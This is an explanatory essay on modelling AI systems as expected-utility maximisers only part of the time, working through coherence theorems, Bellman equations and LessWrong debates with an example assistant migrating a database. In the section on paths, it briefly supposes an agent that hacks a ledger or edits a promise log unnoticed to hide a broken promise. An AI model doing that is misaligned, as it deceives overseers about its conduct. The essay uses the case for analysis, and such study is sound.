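# Modelling an AI system as a coherent agent only part of the time

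## The question and the terms it needs

Economists, decision theorists and AI researchers often predict what an agent will do by treating it as an *expected-utility maximiser*. Such an agent has a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome, and it makes the choice with the highest probability-weighted average utility. Anyone who knows what the agent wants and believes can work out its choice in a situation where nobody has yet seen it act. But people, firms and AI systems often act out of habit or follow a rule, and at those times their goals are a poor guide to their behaviour. One response is to drop the model, and another is to use it part of the time, treating a system as a maximiser when its long-term goals determine what it does and describing it by its habits or rules when those determine it instead.

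Suppose an AI assistant spends six weeks moving a company's records to a new database and never breaks a promise. In the first week a tool fails, and the assistant finds another. In the second the budget shrinks, and it reorders the work. Someone who knew only that it was working to move the records by the deadline would have predicted both responses, at least roughly. On Monday of the third week it promises a colleague that the shared server will stay up until Friday. On Wednesday it finds that a restart would save two days. Nobody would notice the restart, but the assistant still waits until Friday. The goal alone gives the wrong prediction for Wednesday, and "it keeps its promises" gives the right one, but the second description doesn't help predict the first two weeks, when no promise was involved. The two descriptions give different predictions only when breaking a promise would help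 the project on balance. If breaking this one would have lost the assistant its colleague's help and so delayed the project, both would have predicted that it would wait. The practical question is which model predicts the system's behaviour at which moment, and whether anyone can tell in advance which one applies.

### States, policies and values

A *state* is everything about the world at one moment that affects what can happen next. It might include the facts that 120 of 400 tables have been moved, the server is running, and a promise is outstanding until Friday. An *action* is what the agent does in a state, such as copying the next table. A *policy* is the rule that gives the agent's action in each state at each time, such as "Copy the smallest table left, and write documentation whenever the server is down."

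A *Markov decision process* combines states and actions with a transition rule, which gives the probability of each possible next state from the present state and action alone. The migration is an example as long as the state records everything relevant. If the state leaves out what the assistant promised its colleague on Monday, a policy over those states can keep that promise only by luck. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, John Wentworth and David Lorell likewise warn that the agent in their model has no memory apart from the state.

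A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome in a stated class, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Suppose the assistant's utility function assigns 10 to records moved on time, 4 to records moved late and 0 to records lost. The *expected utility* of an action is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. On the last night, a careful copy has a 70% chance of finishing on time and a 30% chance of finishing late, so its expected utility is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2. A fast copy has a 90% chance of finishing on time and a 10% chance of losing the records, so its expected utility is 9.0. An assistant that maximises expected utility would run the fast copy. If it assigned −20 to lost records, the fast copy's expected utility would be 7.0, and the assistant would choose the careful copy.

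The *value function* gives, for each state and time, the best expected total that the agent can still reach from there. For the last night of the migration, on the first scale, it is 9.0. The *Bellman equation*, which takes its name from the mathematician Richard Bellman, computes such values backwards from the end:

$$V(s,t)=\max_a\Big[\,r(s,a,t)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s',t+1)\Big],\qquad V(s,T)=U(s).$$

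Here $s$ is the present state, $a$ an action, $s'$ a possible next state, $P$ its probability, $T$ the final time and $U$ the utility of the final state. The term $r$ is any immediate payoff from the action itself. The sum after it is the action's *continuation value*, the best total the agent can still obtain after the action. Suppose that on the night before the last, the assistant can start copying at once, with an 80% chance of reaching the state worth 9.0 and a 20% chance of a crash that makes the job late (worth 4). Or it can test the server first, which always leads to a state worth 7. The continuation values are 0.8 × 9.0 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.0 and 7. Neither action has an immediate payoff, so the assistant starts copying, and the value of that night's state is 8.0.

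Wentworth and Lorell use a simpler version in which nothing happens by chance, $r$ is always zero and only the final state has value. The equation then reduces to picking the reachable next state with the highest value at each step. They say that chance in the transitions would be easy to add, but that uncertainty about which state the agent is in "completely destroys the proof". An assistant that learns about the server from logs and emails always has that uncertainty, so the mathematics is only a guide to how real systems behave.

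*Revealed preference* is preference as choices show it. When both copies are available, the assistant runs the fast one, and so reveals a preference for it over the careful one. The notion requires a view about what the options are, but not about what goes on inside the agent. A commenter under *What do people mean when they say that something will become more ...*, a post about what it would take for an AI to count as closer to a perfect maximiser, describes a bowl of cherries, plums and oranges, from which the commenter tends to take whatever they have not had lately. These look inconsistent as choices between kinds of fruit, but fine as choices of a varied diet. Behaviour starts to reveal something once one has fixed what the preferences may be about, so the commenter goes too far in concluding that it reveals nothing without the motive.

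An agent is *coherent* when it chooses as if to maximise one non-constant utility function over a stated class of outcomes. The function must be non-constant because every policy would be optimal if all outcomes had the same utility. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* illustrates incoherence with an example from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, in which someone who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco and San Jose to Oakland will spend a lot of money on taxis. Coherence arguments generalise this example to the claim that an agent whose choices fit no consistent ordering does worse, by its own standards, than it could have done.

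People dispute how much of this has been proved. *There are no coherence theorems* reviews the results usually cited and argues that none of them establishes that an agent which no utility function can represent is liable to choose a worse course of action than another available to it. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem has a more modest conclusion and doesn't involve traders or taxis. It states that some policies are not optimal under any assignment of values to final states, except the uniform one, which makes every policy optimal.

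### The suggestion of September 2024

The idea of modelling an agent as coherent only part of the time comes from a September 2024 comment thread on the LessWrong post *Another argument against maximizer-centric alignment paradigms* (a variant of the title has "utility-centric"). The post's author had been reading *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI, and had come to think that much of the fear stemmed from imagining only one kind of system, which has fixed goals from the moment it is turned on and pursues them ruthlessly. Language models had since made other kinds easier to imagine. Thane Ruthenis replied that the arguments for danger concern only general systems able to reshape the world on their own as humans do, and that any such system would necessarily be well approximated as a game-theoretic agent.

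Another commenter doubted that people, companies or countries fit that description, if it means maximisers whose utility depends on how matter is arranged at one specific time in the future. Without such a restriction, the commenter added, even a rock counts as maximising the utility function "behave like a rock".

Jeremy Gillen then joined the discussion and agreed that coherence arguments assume a goal about the future, but he thought the goal could concern several moments, a total over time or a long period, as well as a single moment. He granted that the argument starts to fail when an agent's preferences over its immediate actions are stronger than its preferences over the future those actions bring about. Even then, he added, "it could be reasonable to model the system as a coherent agent" at times when near-term constraints do not settle its actions and longer-term goals dominate.

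A *far goal* is a preference about states of the world well after the action that serves it, and it enters the Bellman equation through the continuation value. A *near-term preference* is about the present action or its immediate result, and it enters through $r$. Gillen's exception is the case in which differences in $r$ are much larger than differences in continuation value. A *far-goal period* is a stretch in which differences in continuation value determine every action. A *near-term period* is a stretch in which near-term preferences or habits determine the action, regardless of the far goal.

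Gillen expected far-goal periods on the grounds that people build intelligent agents because they know more about the outcome they want than about how to get there. He later wrote that an agent with overriding preferences about every immediate action would be "pretty useless". This is a decent reason to think that useful systems have such periods, but it doesn't indicate how long they last.

A user called faul_sname replied that many people prefer not to lie even when they are sure that the lie would help them and nobody would catch them. faul_sname expected cooperation among many agents to favour rules of this kind. Gillen accepted that people sometimes have such preferences and gave habits as another example, but added that behaviour which holds up against new obstacles tends to come from goals about the future. But faul_sname was describing rules, which differ from habits. A *habit* is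 a response that a cue triggers and that does not change when the value of its outcome changes. A *rule* is a near-term preference for or against a kind of action, either absolute or with a finite weight.

Rules of the sort faul_sname had in mind may rarely affect what an agent does. A person who will not commit murder can still get very rich, because the refusal hardly ever blocks a step that the plan needs. Working out the exact negative dollar value they place on a murder wouldn't help them. If the assistant's promises are like this, the rule applies for all six weeks but changes the assistant's behaviour on only one Wednesday, and the maximiser model works well the rest of the time. Habits could make the model fail much more often, since an everyday cue can trigger one many times a day.

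The thread supports the idea with a hedged sentence and some observations about ordinary human life. Gillen gave no test for when longer-term goals dominate, and he left open whether the longer-term goal has to be the same in every period. An assistant that worked for speed in the first two weeks and for low cost in the fourth might look coherent in each period without being one agent with one goal. A rule may also affect behaviour long before it forbids anything. An assistant that can foresee that it will keep its promises has an ordinary maximising reason to make fewer of them.

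### Containing a utility function, fitting one, and being predictable from one

Disputes about utility functions last a long time partly because people mean different things. *What are we assuming about utility functions?* aims to separate the hypotheses, starting with the hypothesis that the first artificial general intelligence will behave "as if" it were maximising some utility function. "As if" marks this as a claim about behaviour, which is easy to confuse with a claim about how the system works internally.

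A system *contains* a utility function if some part of it scores outcomes and the system acts on the scores. The chess program Stockfish comes close, since it scores positions and searches for moves that lead to good ones. Somebody would have to look inside a neural network to find out whether it contains a utility function. Knowing its loss function is not enough, because engineers use that to adjust the network during training. *Another argument against maximizer-centric alignment paradigms* rightly distinguishes the loss function from a utility function that the finished system uses.

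A utility function can *represent* a system if maximising that function would yield the same choices the system makes. The classic result, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, shows that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility exactly when its preferences over gambles satisfy four axioms, including that it can compare any two gambles and that its preferences do not run in circles. The theorem does not describe how the agent makes its choices internally. If there is no limit on what utility may attach to, any behaviour maximises some utility function, even a rock's. A commenter under *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* complains that people "flip-flop" between this unobjectionable claim and a much murkier one, that the system will look like a maximiser "internally" or in its use of the resources that would make it dangerous. The complaint is fair, because the alarming conclusions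 need more than representation.

Another claim is that a utility function usefully *predicts* the system. In a comment under *What do people mean when they say that something will become more ...*, one reader writes that "utility maximizer" is part of our model of a system, not of the system itself, and that models trade simplicity against accuracy. The short description "win at chess" predicts Stockfish very well. For a human player, the model also needs a rating, such as 1950, to show how well they pursue that goal. Some Go programs play to win but behave as if certain cyclic patterns on the board were unbeatable, so the model needs an exception for those patterns. Such exceptions are like epicycles, the extra circles astronomers once added to planetary orbits, and the more of them a model needs, the less useful it is. The reader adds that a model's usefulness depends on who is predicting.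 A person may look like a maximiser to a much less intelligent observer and nothing like one to a far more intelligent one.

One of these claims can be true of a system when another is false. A table listing a strong move for every chess position would contain no scores, but we could still predict its moves by assuming it aims to win. A utility function can represent the rock's behaviour, but nobody needs it, because "it stays where it is" predicts that behaviour just as well. The Go programs may well score positions, yet assuming they aim to win gives wrong predictions when a cyclic pattern appears.

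Gillen's suggestion is about prediction. Elsewhere in the same thread he says that little can be known about an agent's detailed internal structure, because an algorithm can always be implemented in many ways, and that what matters is how the agent's behaviour generalises. A part-time model of the assistant has the same form as the description of the Go programs. Under this model, the assistant finishes the migration except when a promise prevents it. The exception is useful only if it identifies the Wednesdays beforehand, not if the modeller adds it each time the assistant does something the modeller did not expect from the goal.

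A more basic objection is that utility is the wrong description to begin with. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) surveys the limits of rational choice theory as an account of how people behave, and argues that utility representations neglect the possible incommensurability of values, where two things matter but no rate of exchange holds between them. Keeping a promise and meeting a deadline might be such a pair. A part-time model can still work when only one of the two bears on the action, which is some argument in its favour. When both do, the model has to specify which takes priority, and a scale for deadlines alone cannot do that.

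Deciding whether the maximiser model is justified for a given system and stretch of time therefore means judging a claim about prediction. The first step is to specify what the far goal may be about, because otherwise no behaviour could count against the model. The next is to identify the periods in which such a goal determines the action, and to work out how the agent plans during them around rules that will bind it later. The model then has to be tested, by checking whether habit, rule or planning controls behaviour in each period and by comparing it with rival models on behaviour that wasn't used to draw the boundaries. Long runs of language-model agents provide evidence on how real systems fare. The last step is to ask whether the division between periods will hold as the system and its surroundings change.

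## Decide what the goal may be about

Any behaviour maximises some utility function, just as a rock maximises the utility function "behave like a rock". Rohin Shah, an AI researcher, turned this into a well-known objection in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. He was answering the argument that people should model an agent much smarter than themselves as an expected-utility maximiser, because they could hardly spot an incoherent choice that the agent had missed. Many people think that such maximisers are dangerous. Shah replied that the label fits any agent. If a utility function assigns 1 to the agent's whole history of actions and 0 to every other history, the agent has maximised utility perfectly. The assistant in the migration example would be a maximiser even if it wiped the server on its second day and renamed folders for the rest of the six weeks.

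Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, looked for a version of the claim that avoids the objection but found none he liked. If outcomes are whole histories, Shah's construction always works. If they are states of the world at a moment, a traveller who pays $50 for each of three trips that end back in San Francisco, much like Omohundro's taxi passenger, looks incoherent, as one would hope. But some sensible aims no longer fit. Ngo's example is a person who wants to write a book that somebody will read every year for a thousand years. No single year's state shows whether that happened, since people may have lost or forged the records. Shah gave him the example of a musician who wants to play a whole song and would not be content to play the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest. Ngo concluded that people should stop using formal coherence to predict real behaviour and instead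 talk about "goal-directedness", an openly subjective notion.

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) disagrees with both of them about what advanced AI will tend to be like. Someone judging one particular system doesn't need to settle that dispute, but they do need to decide in advance which outcomes its goal may be about. That class of outcomes has to be narrow enough that the system could have turned out not to be a maximiser.

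### Payoffs on actions allow everything

The objection has an exact form in the Bellman equation. In *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, John Wentworth claims that some short-term utility function fits any value function at all, and he sketches a proof in a comment underneath. Take any numbers $V(x,t)$, one for each state and time, even random ones. When nothing happens by chance, the Bellman equation requires

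$$V(x,t)=\max_a\big[\,r(x,a,t)+V(x',t+1)\big],$$

where $x'$ is the state to which action $a$ leads. Now set the immediate payoff to

$$r(x,a,t)=V(x,t)-V(x',t+1).$$

The bracket equals $V(x,t)$ for every action, so the equation holds everywhere. Wentworth's comment has the subtraction in the wrong order. If the current state has value 8 and the next has value 9, the payoff must be −1, because −1 + 9 = 8. The reversed subtraction gives a payoff of +1, which would make the total 10.

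Every action so far gets the same total, so every policy is optimal and we haven't yet explained any behaviour. We can single out a policy by subtracting 1 from the payoff of every action it does not take. The policy's own action still totals $V(x,t)$ and every other action totals $V(x,t)-1$, so the policy is now the only optimal one. In the simplest case, $V$ is zero throughout, and the agent gets 0 for doing what it does and −1 for doing anything else. The final state can have any utility, because the payoffs can be set to compensate for it. Even if an assistant's utility function ranked safely moved records highest, some payoffs would still make wiping the server optimal.

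### What final states alone rule out

*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, by Wentworth and Lorell, removes the immediate payoffs and assigns utility only to the final state. A policy is then optimal if, from every state and at every time, it leads to the best final state the agent could still reach. Wentworth and Lorell also describe exactly which policies are optimal only if every final state has the same utility.

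Their example is a policy of always staying put, in a world where the agent can get from any state to any other in one step. An agent that starts in state 1 stays there although it could have gone anywhere, so state 1 must be at least as good as every other final state. The same reasoning applies to every other starting state, so all the final states must be equally good. A rock that stays put therefore shows no preference among final states, at least in a world where rocks can go anywhere. A real rock can't go anywhere else, so staying put is optimal for every utility function.

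*Coherence of Caches and Agents* has an example with three snacks. An agent holding a cookie at time 1 takes an action that leaves it with a carrot at time 2, when it could have kept the cookie. If it holds a carrot, it ends up with a pizza rather than keep the carrot, and if it holds a pizza, it ends up with a cookie. Let time 2 be the end. If these choices are optimal, then

$$U(\text{carrot})\ge U(\text{cookie}),\quad U(\text{pizza})\ge U(\text{carrot}),\quad U(\text{cookie})\ge U(\text{pizza}),$$

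and all three snacks have the same utility. Wentworth considers two rules for ties. If the agent has to randomise between equally good options, a choice that it makes every time reveals a strict preference, each ≥ becomes >, and no utility function fits. If the agent may break ties however it likes, as the theorem allows, the uniform function still fits, and one has to exclude it by hand.

The general proof extends this to choices made before the end. Suppose that at some time the agent could go to A or B from either of two states, and that it goes to A from one and to B from the other. If the policy is optimal, the first choice requires $V(A)\ge V(B)$ and the second requires $V(B)\ge V(A)$, so the two values are equal. The value of A is the utility of the final state the agent reaches from A, and the same holds for B, so those two final states must have equal utility. Wentworth and Lorell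 call such a pair of choices an inconsistent revealed preference between the two final states. Equality is transitive, so if these ties connect all the final states, the policy can be optimal only for a uniform utility function.

Wentworth and Lorell still have to show that no other policies fail in this way. They group together final states that must tie. They then claim that preferences between the groups cannot run in a circle, "since any cycle would be another inconsistent preference", and number the groups from worst to best. This doesn't follow, because they define an inconsistent revealed preference as a single pair that the agent chooses both ways. Suppose the snack agent can only keep what it has or make the one swap described above. It chooses between cookie and carrot only when it holds a cookie, and then it takes the carrot, so it never takes the cookie over the carrot. The agent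 also chooses only one way in each of the other two pairs. No pair produces a tie, so each snack is its own group. But the preferences between these groups run in a circle of three, so no non-uniform utility function fits the policy.

The theorem is easy to repair. We can draw an arrow from each final state in which the policy ends to every other final state that the agent could have reached instead, starting from the same state at the same time. An arrow from X to Y means that $U(X)$ must be at least $U(Y)$, and the policy is optimal exactly when the utilities satisfy all these inequalities. Two final states must have equal utility whenever arrows lead from one to the other and back, directly or through other states, so circles of any length now count. If every final state is connected to every other in this way, all the utilities are equal. Otherwise, at least one group of tied states has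 no arrow entering from outside. If we give the states in that group a utility of 1 and all others 0, every inequality holds, because only an arrow entering the group could violate one. The policy is then optimal for a non-uniform utility function. The theorem is therefore true once "inconsistent" covers longer circles, which is presumably what Wentworth and Lorell had in mind.

A policy can pass this test and still be mostly incoherent. With a hundred snacks, the agent could trade ninety-nine of them in a circle and still pass, because it never chose the hundredth over any of the others. Wentworth says that circular preferences in such cases make the value function "a little more trivial". Anyone applying the test should check how many of the agent's choices the surviving utility function explains and how many are ties under it.

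Circular choices also matter less when they come early. If the agent can still swap any snack for any other later, the snacks all have the same value until then, and trading them in a circle does no harm. An assistant that tries three copying tools in turn and then goes back to the first has shown no inconsistency unless the detour used up time it needed before the deadline.

Real agents make mistakes, and the result weakens gradually as the mistakes get larger. If each choice may fall short of the best by up to $\epsilon$, two states that the agent chooses both ways can differ in value by at most $\epsilon$, and the three snacks by at most $2\epsilon$. A circle of $n$ states allows a difference of up to $(n-1)\epsilon$, so a long circle doesn't constrain an error-prone agent very much. Researchers have turned shortfalls like these into numerical scores. The argument also applies to part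 of a run, with the state at the end of that part in place of the final state.

None of this requires knowing what the agent wants. Wentworth gives the example of a game in which a player has ten turns to transform a whole number between 0 and 99. The four permitted operations turn 23 into 23, 25, 22 or 70. If the player keeps a table of each number's value at each turn, the entry for 23 at turn 5 must equal the highest of the entries for those four numbers at turn 6, whatever the final numbers are worth. A system whose stored values break this relation can still maximise a utility function over final states, contrary to Wentworth's conclusion. For example, adding 3 to every entry for turn 5 breaks the relation but doesn't change the player's moves, because the player compares only entries for the same turn. A faulty table is a reason to look at the system's choices, but for most AI systems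 nobody has a table to inspect.

### Final states, states along the way, and actions

The theorem places all the value at the end, which doesn't suit every far goal. In the 2024 thread, Jeremy Gillen said that a coherent agent's goal could also concern several moments, or a total over time. When a reader of the toy theorem asked Wentworth about a similar extension, he accepted it for occasional payoffs, provided there is plenty of "empty space" between them with no payoff. He argued that someone who can freely choose the payoffs at each step can simply reward whatever the policy does. He and Lorell compare this to an electric field. Someone who can place charges anywhere can produce any field, but the equations allow far fewer fields in a vacuum.

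Who is right depends on whether the payoffs attach to actions or to states. Wentworth's argument works for payoffs on actions, for the reason already given. A payoff on a state can reward an action only through the state it leads to, and it rewards every other route to that state equally. Take the agent that always stays put, and give every state a payoff at every time, allowing the payoffs to change over time. By the earlier argument, all the payoffs after the last step must be equal. The same argument then applies to the step before, and so on back to the first choice. The policy is therefore optimal only if all states have the same payoff as each other at each time after the first choice, even though the run contains no empty stretch.

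Letting payoffs change over time removes the connection between choices made at different times. Suppose the assistant must put the records on server A or server B for good, and the project ends on Wednesday. From one starting point it can choose on Monday and picks A, and from another it cannot choose until Tuesday and picks B. If only Wednesday's state has utility, A and B must tie. If Tuesday's state can have its own payoff, they needn't, because having the records on A by Tuesday could be worth 1 and having them on B at the end 0.5, with all other payoffs zero. But if a day with the records on A is worth the same amount whenever it falls, and likewise for B, they must tie again. Monday's choice implies that two days on A are worth at least as much as two on B, and Tuesday's choice implies that one day on B is worth at least as much as one on A.

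A small example shows roughly how much each version excludes. An agent has two turns, and at each turn it may keep the snack it holds or swap it for either of the other two. A policy specifies a choice for each of the three snacks at each turn, so there are 3⁶ = 729 policies. The table shows how many are optimal only when the payoffs affected by the agent's choices are all uniform.

| What has value | Policies ruled out, of 729 |
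|---|---|
| The final state only | 162 |
| The state after each turn, with payoffs that may change | 36 |
| The state after each turn, with payoffs that stay fixed | 540 |
| Each action in each state, with payoffs that may change | 0 |

If the goal can only be about final states, the first turn makes no difference, because every snack is still available at the second. A policy fails when its second turn takes the three snacks to three different snacks. This happens in 6 of the 27 possible second turns, and each can follow any of 27 first turns, so 6 × 27 = 162 policies fail. If payoffs on states may change, a policy fails only when both turns do this, so 6 × 6 = 36 fail. If payoffs are fixed, a policy fails whenever its two turns together lead to all three snacks, because each snack would have to be the best.

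So in this example, Gillen's total over time rules out more than a utility on final states does, provided that a state counts for the same amount whenever it occurs. If the amounts may change freely over time, Wentworth's worry is mostly justified. The numbers would be different in a world where the agent could not undo its choices, because a utility on final states would then also connect choices made at different times.

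The choice should depend partly on the goal being modelled. Moving the records by the deadline is a goal about a final state, and keeping the server available for as many hours as possible is a goal about a total over time. The goal for Ngo's book, that somebody reads it every year for a thousand years, is neither. A sum of yearly payoffs would score 999 years of readers as nearly perfect, but the author wanted an unbroken thousand and would have failed. If the state also records whether somebody has read the book in every year so far, this becomes a goal about the final state. Writing a goal as a total therefore makes an assumption about the goal, and *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Bowling, Martin and colleagues, sets out to specify completely what a goal must be like for that assumption to hold.

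Decision theory doesn't limit the modeller to one added fact. *Aggregating utility across time* defends a view on which every decision is really a one-off, with outcomes that reflect whatever the agent now cares about in a sequence of choices and its consequences. That seems right as an account of what an agent may care about. But someone trying to predict an agent has to restrict what outcomes can include, because otherwise Shah's construction applies again.

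An agent can also have goals of more than one kind. A commenter under *Coherence of Caches and Agents* thought the post implied a false choice between an agent that coherently pursues a long-term goal and a rock. The commenter gave the example of Bob, who wants to get out of debt eventually but also wants always to act with honour and integrity. A model of Bob needs to assign utility to final states and to a few actions. Its predictions can be tested as long as the modeller chooses those actions and their utilities beforehand. If any action may have any utility, Bob's debts no longer affect the prediction.

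### When paths never meet

The theorem requires different routes to the same place. Steve Byrnes, another AI researcher, pointed out that it is empty when the agent always starts from the same state and the world branches like a tree, with only one way to reach each final state, because one can then explain any path by supposing that the agent wanted to end up where it did. Wentworth conceded that this was technically correct. The problem extends to whole policies. If the utility of each final state is minus the number of times the agent would have to depart from its policy to get there, that policy is the only optimal one from every branch of the tree.

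A common way to describe a language model as an agent is to treat the text so far as the state and adding a token (a word or part of a word) as the action. Two texts that have diverged never become the same again, whatever the model adds. A commenter under *Coherence of Caches and Agents* observed that every language model is therefore coherent under this description, and found this unsatisfying. The same problem arises when a modeller takes an agent's full log as its state.

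Even when paths meet, a modeller can separate them by including history in the state. A reader of the toy theorem gave the example of an agent that can reach Prize Room A or Prize Room B from either of two doors. It goes to A from the front door and to B from the side door. If the outcomes are just the rooms, A and B must have equal value for this behaviour to be optimal. But suppose the state also records the route, each prize is worth 5, and going straight ahead adds 3. If A is straight ahead from the front door and B is straight ahead from the side door, the agent gets 8 for going straight and 5 for turning, so its policy is strictly optimal. "A by the front door" and "A by the side door" are now separate outcomes, so the two doors no longer offer the same choice.

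Ngo observed that, strictly speaking, real agents are always in this position. The traveller in his example returns to San Francisco older and with new memories. A person who refuses an ice cream and accepts one a second later remembers refusing the first, so the two offers differ. People ignore such differences when they call someone inconsistent, and a modeller has to decide which ones to ignore.

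Byrnes grants that, given the laws of physics and unlimited computing power, one could translate "never tell a lie" into an absurdly complicated preference about air molecules on 1 January 2050. But in practice, many paths lead to what is, as far as anyone can measure, the same state. An agent that cares what a ledger shows in 2050 can do as it pleases for 25 years and then hack the ledger. If nobody could alter the ledger, Byrnes would treat the preference as being about the path. This suggests a test for the assistant. If it cares only about what the promise log shows at the end of the project, it can restart the server on Wednesday and edit the log. If it could edit the log unnoticed and still leaves the server running until Friday, its preference is about what it does, and the modeller shouldn't describe that as a far goal.

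An observer can't tell from a single run alone whether a system is coherent, even in a world where different paths can lead to the same state. If the final state of a migration has a utility of 1 and every other state has 0, then every step was optimal, because every step kept the final state within reach. By the same reasoning, the traveller wanted to be in San Francisco with $150 less. The proof compares choices made at the same time from different states, and one run contains only one state at each time. To find a contradiction, the observer must assume something about the goal, such as that it doesn't include losing money, or start the system from several different states and see where it goes. People can't restart one another this way, but they can often restart software. A goal that adds up fixed payoffs is easier to refute. If an agent is free to take any snack at each of three turns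 and takes each snack once, that run already shows that it ranks none above the others.

Partial observation causes a different problem. The assistant reads logs and emails and never sees the server directly. Suppose the server is in the same condition on two occasions, but one log warns of a failing disk and the other doesn't. The assistant copies the records at once in the first case and runs a test in the second. If we define the state as the server's condition, these choices look inconsistent, though they make sense given what the assistant had read. Defining the state as the assistant's beliefs removes the inconsistency. But those beliefs can depend on everything it has read so far, which brings back the tree. Ngo added that nobody can deduce an agent's beliefs from its behaviour, and that some bizarre set of initial beliefs would justify any finite stretch of behaviour. One could insist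 on reasonable beliefs, but there is no consensus on what those are.

An agent that is unsure of its situation may also spend an hour reading logs, or write itself a note, only to know more later. An observer who counts only the tables moved would consider that hour wasted. Randomness in the results of actions is less of a problem. The modeller replaces the arrows between final states with inequalities between probability-weighted averages of utility, and checks whether any non-uniform utilities satisfy all of them.

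### How much work the choice of outcomes does

A commenter under *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* concluded that no system is an optimiser in itself, because every system optimises something under some description of the outcomes. If the outcomes are restricted to resources that people care about, maximisers of those resources look alarming, but the commenter asked for an argument that a future superintelligence would be one of them.

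Wentworth replied that he used to defend the restriction on practical grounds, arguing that developers will train systems to use resources efficiently because they care about resources and can easily measure their use. He still thought this was correct but now preferred an argument from distance. The utility functions that fit an arbitrary system usually concern details close to it in space and time. A system that makes and carries out long-term plans strongly affects things far away, and to do so it must behave roughly as if it were maximising a utility function over those things. This argument requires a notion of space and time but no list of resources, which Wentworth considered a much weaker assumption. The commenter still objected that, for any system, one can look up its distant effects afterwards and choose a description under which exactly those effects were the target.

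Byrnes's tree proves the commenter right on this point, because the theorem is still empty however far away the tree's final states are. The modeller also has to decide which states count as the same, and distance in space or time doesn't determine that. But if the modeller in the snack example decides beforehand that only the final snack matters, that rules out 162 policies, and whether the agent follows one of them is a fact about the agent. If the modeller decides only after seeing the behaviour, the commenter's complaint applies in full.

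Another commenter, replying to Ngo, proposed treating two histories as the same outcome whenever no optimisation process in the world is likely to favour one over the other. An agent that twitches in a random sequence is then not a maximiser of its own twitching, because nothing is likely to favour that exact sequence, so histories with other sequences count as the same outcome. Shah had already granted that nobody would build an agent with a really weird utility function, but pointed out that this is an empirical fact about people. Ngo quoted him with approval and added that coherence arguments don't help much once one is arguing from such facts.

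For someone judging one system, an empirical fact about people is enough. The company in the migration example presumably checks how many tables arrived intact, when they arrived and what the work cost, which is a reasonable first list of outcomes. The list doesn't need to include the order of the commands or the wording of the log. But the state must include any outstanding promise about the server. Otherwise, an assistant that restarts the server on one Wednesday and waits until Friday on another would seem to make opposite choices between the same two options.

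## Find the periods in which far goals decide the action

A modeller who has fixed what the far goal may be about can split the worth of each action into what it is worth in itself and what it is worth for its effects. In a comment under *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, Wentworth writes out the total that an agent typically maximises in a control theory problem. In the notation used so far, it is

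$$U(s_T)+\sum_t r(s_t,a_t,t),$$

where $U$ is the far utility of the final state and each $r$ is a near-term payoff. Rules enter through $r$, and so do likes and dislikes. As a commenter under the same post points out, something can be pleasant or unpleasant right now. If training has left an assistant with a taste for short replies, that belongs in $r$ too. The modeller has to find out, decision by decision, whether the near-term payoffs or the continuation value settles the matter.

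### Leads and spreads

For one decision, let $C(a)$ be the continuation value of action $a$ and $r(a)$ its near-term payoff. Let the lead $g$ be the gap between the highest and second-highest continuation values, and let the spread $\Delta r$ be the gap between the highest and lowest near-term payoffs.

If $\Delta r<g$, the agent takes the action with the highest continuation value, whatever the near-term details. To prove this, call that action $a^*$ and compare it with any other action $a$:

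$$[C(a^*)+r(a^*)]-[C(a)+r(a)]=[C(a^*)-C(a)]+[r(a^*)-r(a)]\ \ge\ g-\Delta r\ >\ 0.$$

The first bracket on the right is at least $g$, and the second is at least $-\Delta r$. The modeller therefore only needs to know that the payoffs are close enough together, not which action has which payoff.

The same argument works with the two sides swapped. Let $h$ be the best action's lead over the next best in near-term payoff, and $\Delta C$ the spread in continuation value across actions. If $h>\Delta C$, the action with the highest near-term payoff beats every other in total value by at least $h-\Delta C$, so the agent takes it. The modeller doesn't need to know what the far goal is, as long as this choice changes the continuation value by at most $\Delta C$. A far goal with much higher stakes could still change which action the agent takes.

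The two conditions cannot both hold. A lead is never larger than the corresponding spread, so together they would give $h\le\Delta r<g\le\Delta C<h$, which is impossible. With only two actions, each lead equals its spread, so one condition holds unless the two spreads are equal. With three or more actions, both conditions can fail. Neither simple model is then guaranteed to be right, although both are right if the same action leads on both counts.

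An option that has no effect on the agent's choice can still make the conditions fail. Suppose the assistant could also delete its colleague's files, which would set the project back and carry a payoff of −100. The spread of near-term payoffs is then at least 100. The modeller should first drop any action that is worse than some other action for both near-term payoff and far goals, since the agent would never take it.

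A far-goal period is a stretch in which $g$ exceeds $\Delta r$ at every decision, and a near-term period is one in which $h$ exceeds $\Delta C$ at every decision. Habits need separate treatment because an agent acting from habit isn't weighing payoffs, so the modeller has to mark the cues that trigger habits.

### The promise on Wednesday

Suppose that finishing the migration on time is worth 8 and that finishing late is worth nothing. On Wednesday, restarting the server makes success certain, and waiting until Friday, as promised, halves the chance. The continuation values are 8 for restarting and 4 for waiting. If breaking a promise carries a penalty of 10, then

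$$\text{keep}=4,\qquad \text{break}=8-10=-2,$$

and the assistant waits. The rule decides, since its lead of 10 exceeds the 4 that the project stands to lose. If the penalty is only 2, breaking the promise gives 8 − 2 = 6, and the assistant restarts the server. The far goal now decides, since its lead of 4 exceeds the spread of 2.

The tipping point is a penalty of 4, but it depends on the project's chance of finishing on time. Suppose a tool has failed and that chance is only 40% even with the restart. Waiting still halves it, so the continuation values are 3.2 with the restart and 1.6 with waiting. The difference is only 1.6, so a penalty of 2 is now enough to keep the promise, although neither the rule nor the project's worth has changed. The modeller therefore has to identify periods by the state of the project as well as by date.

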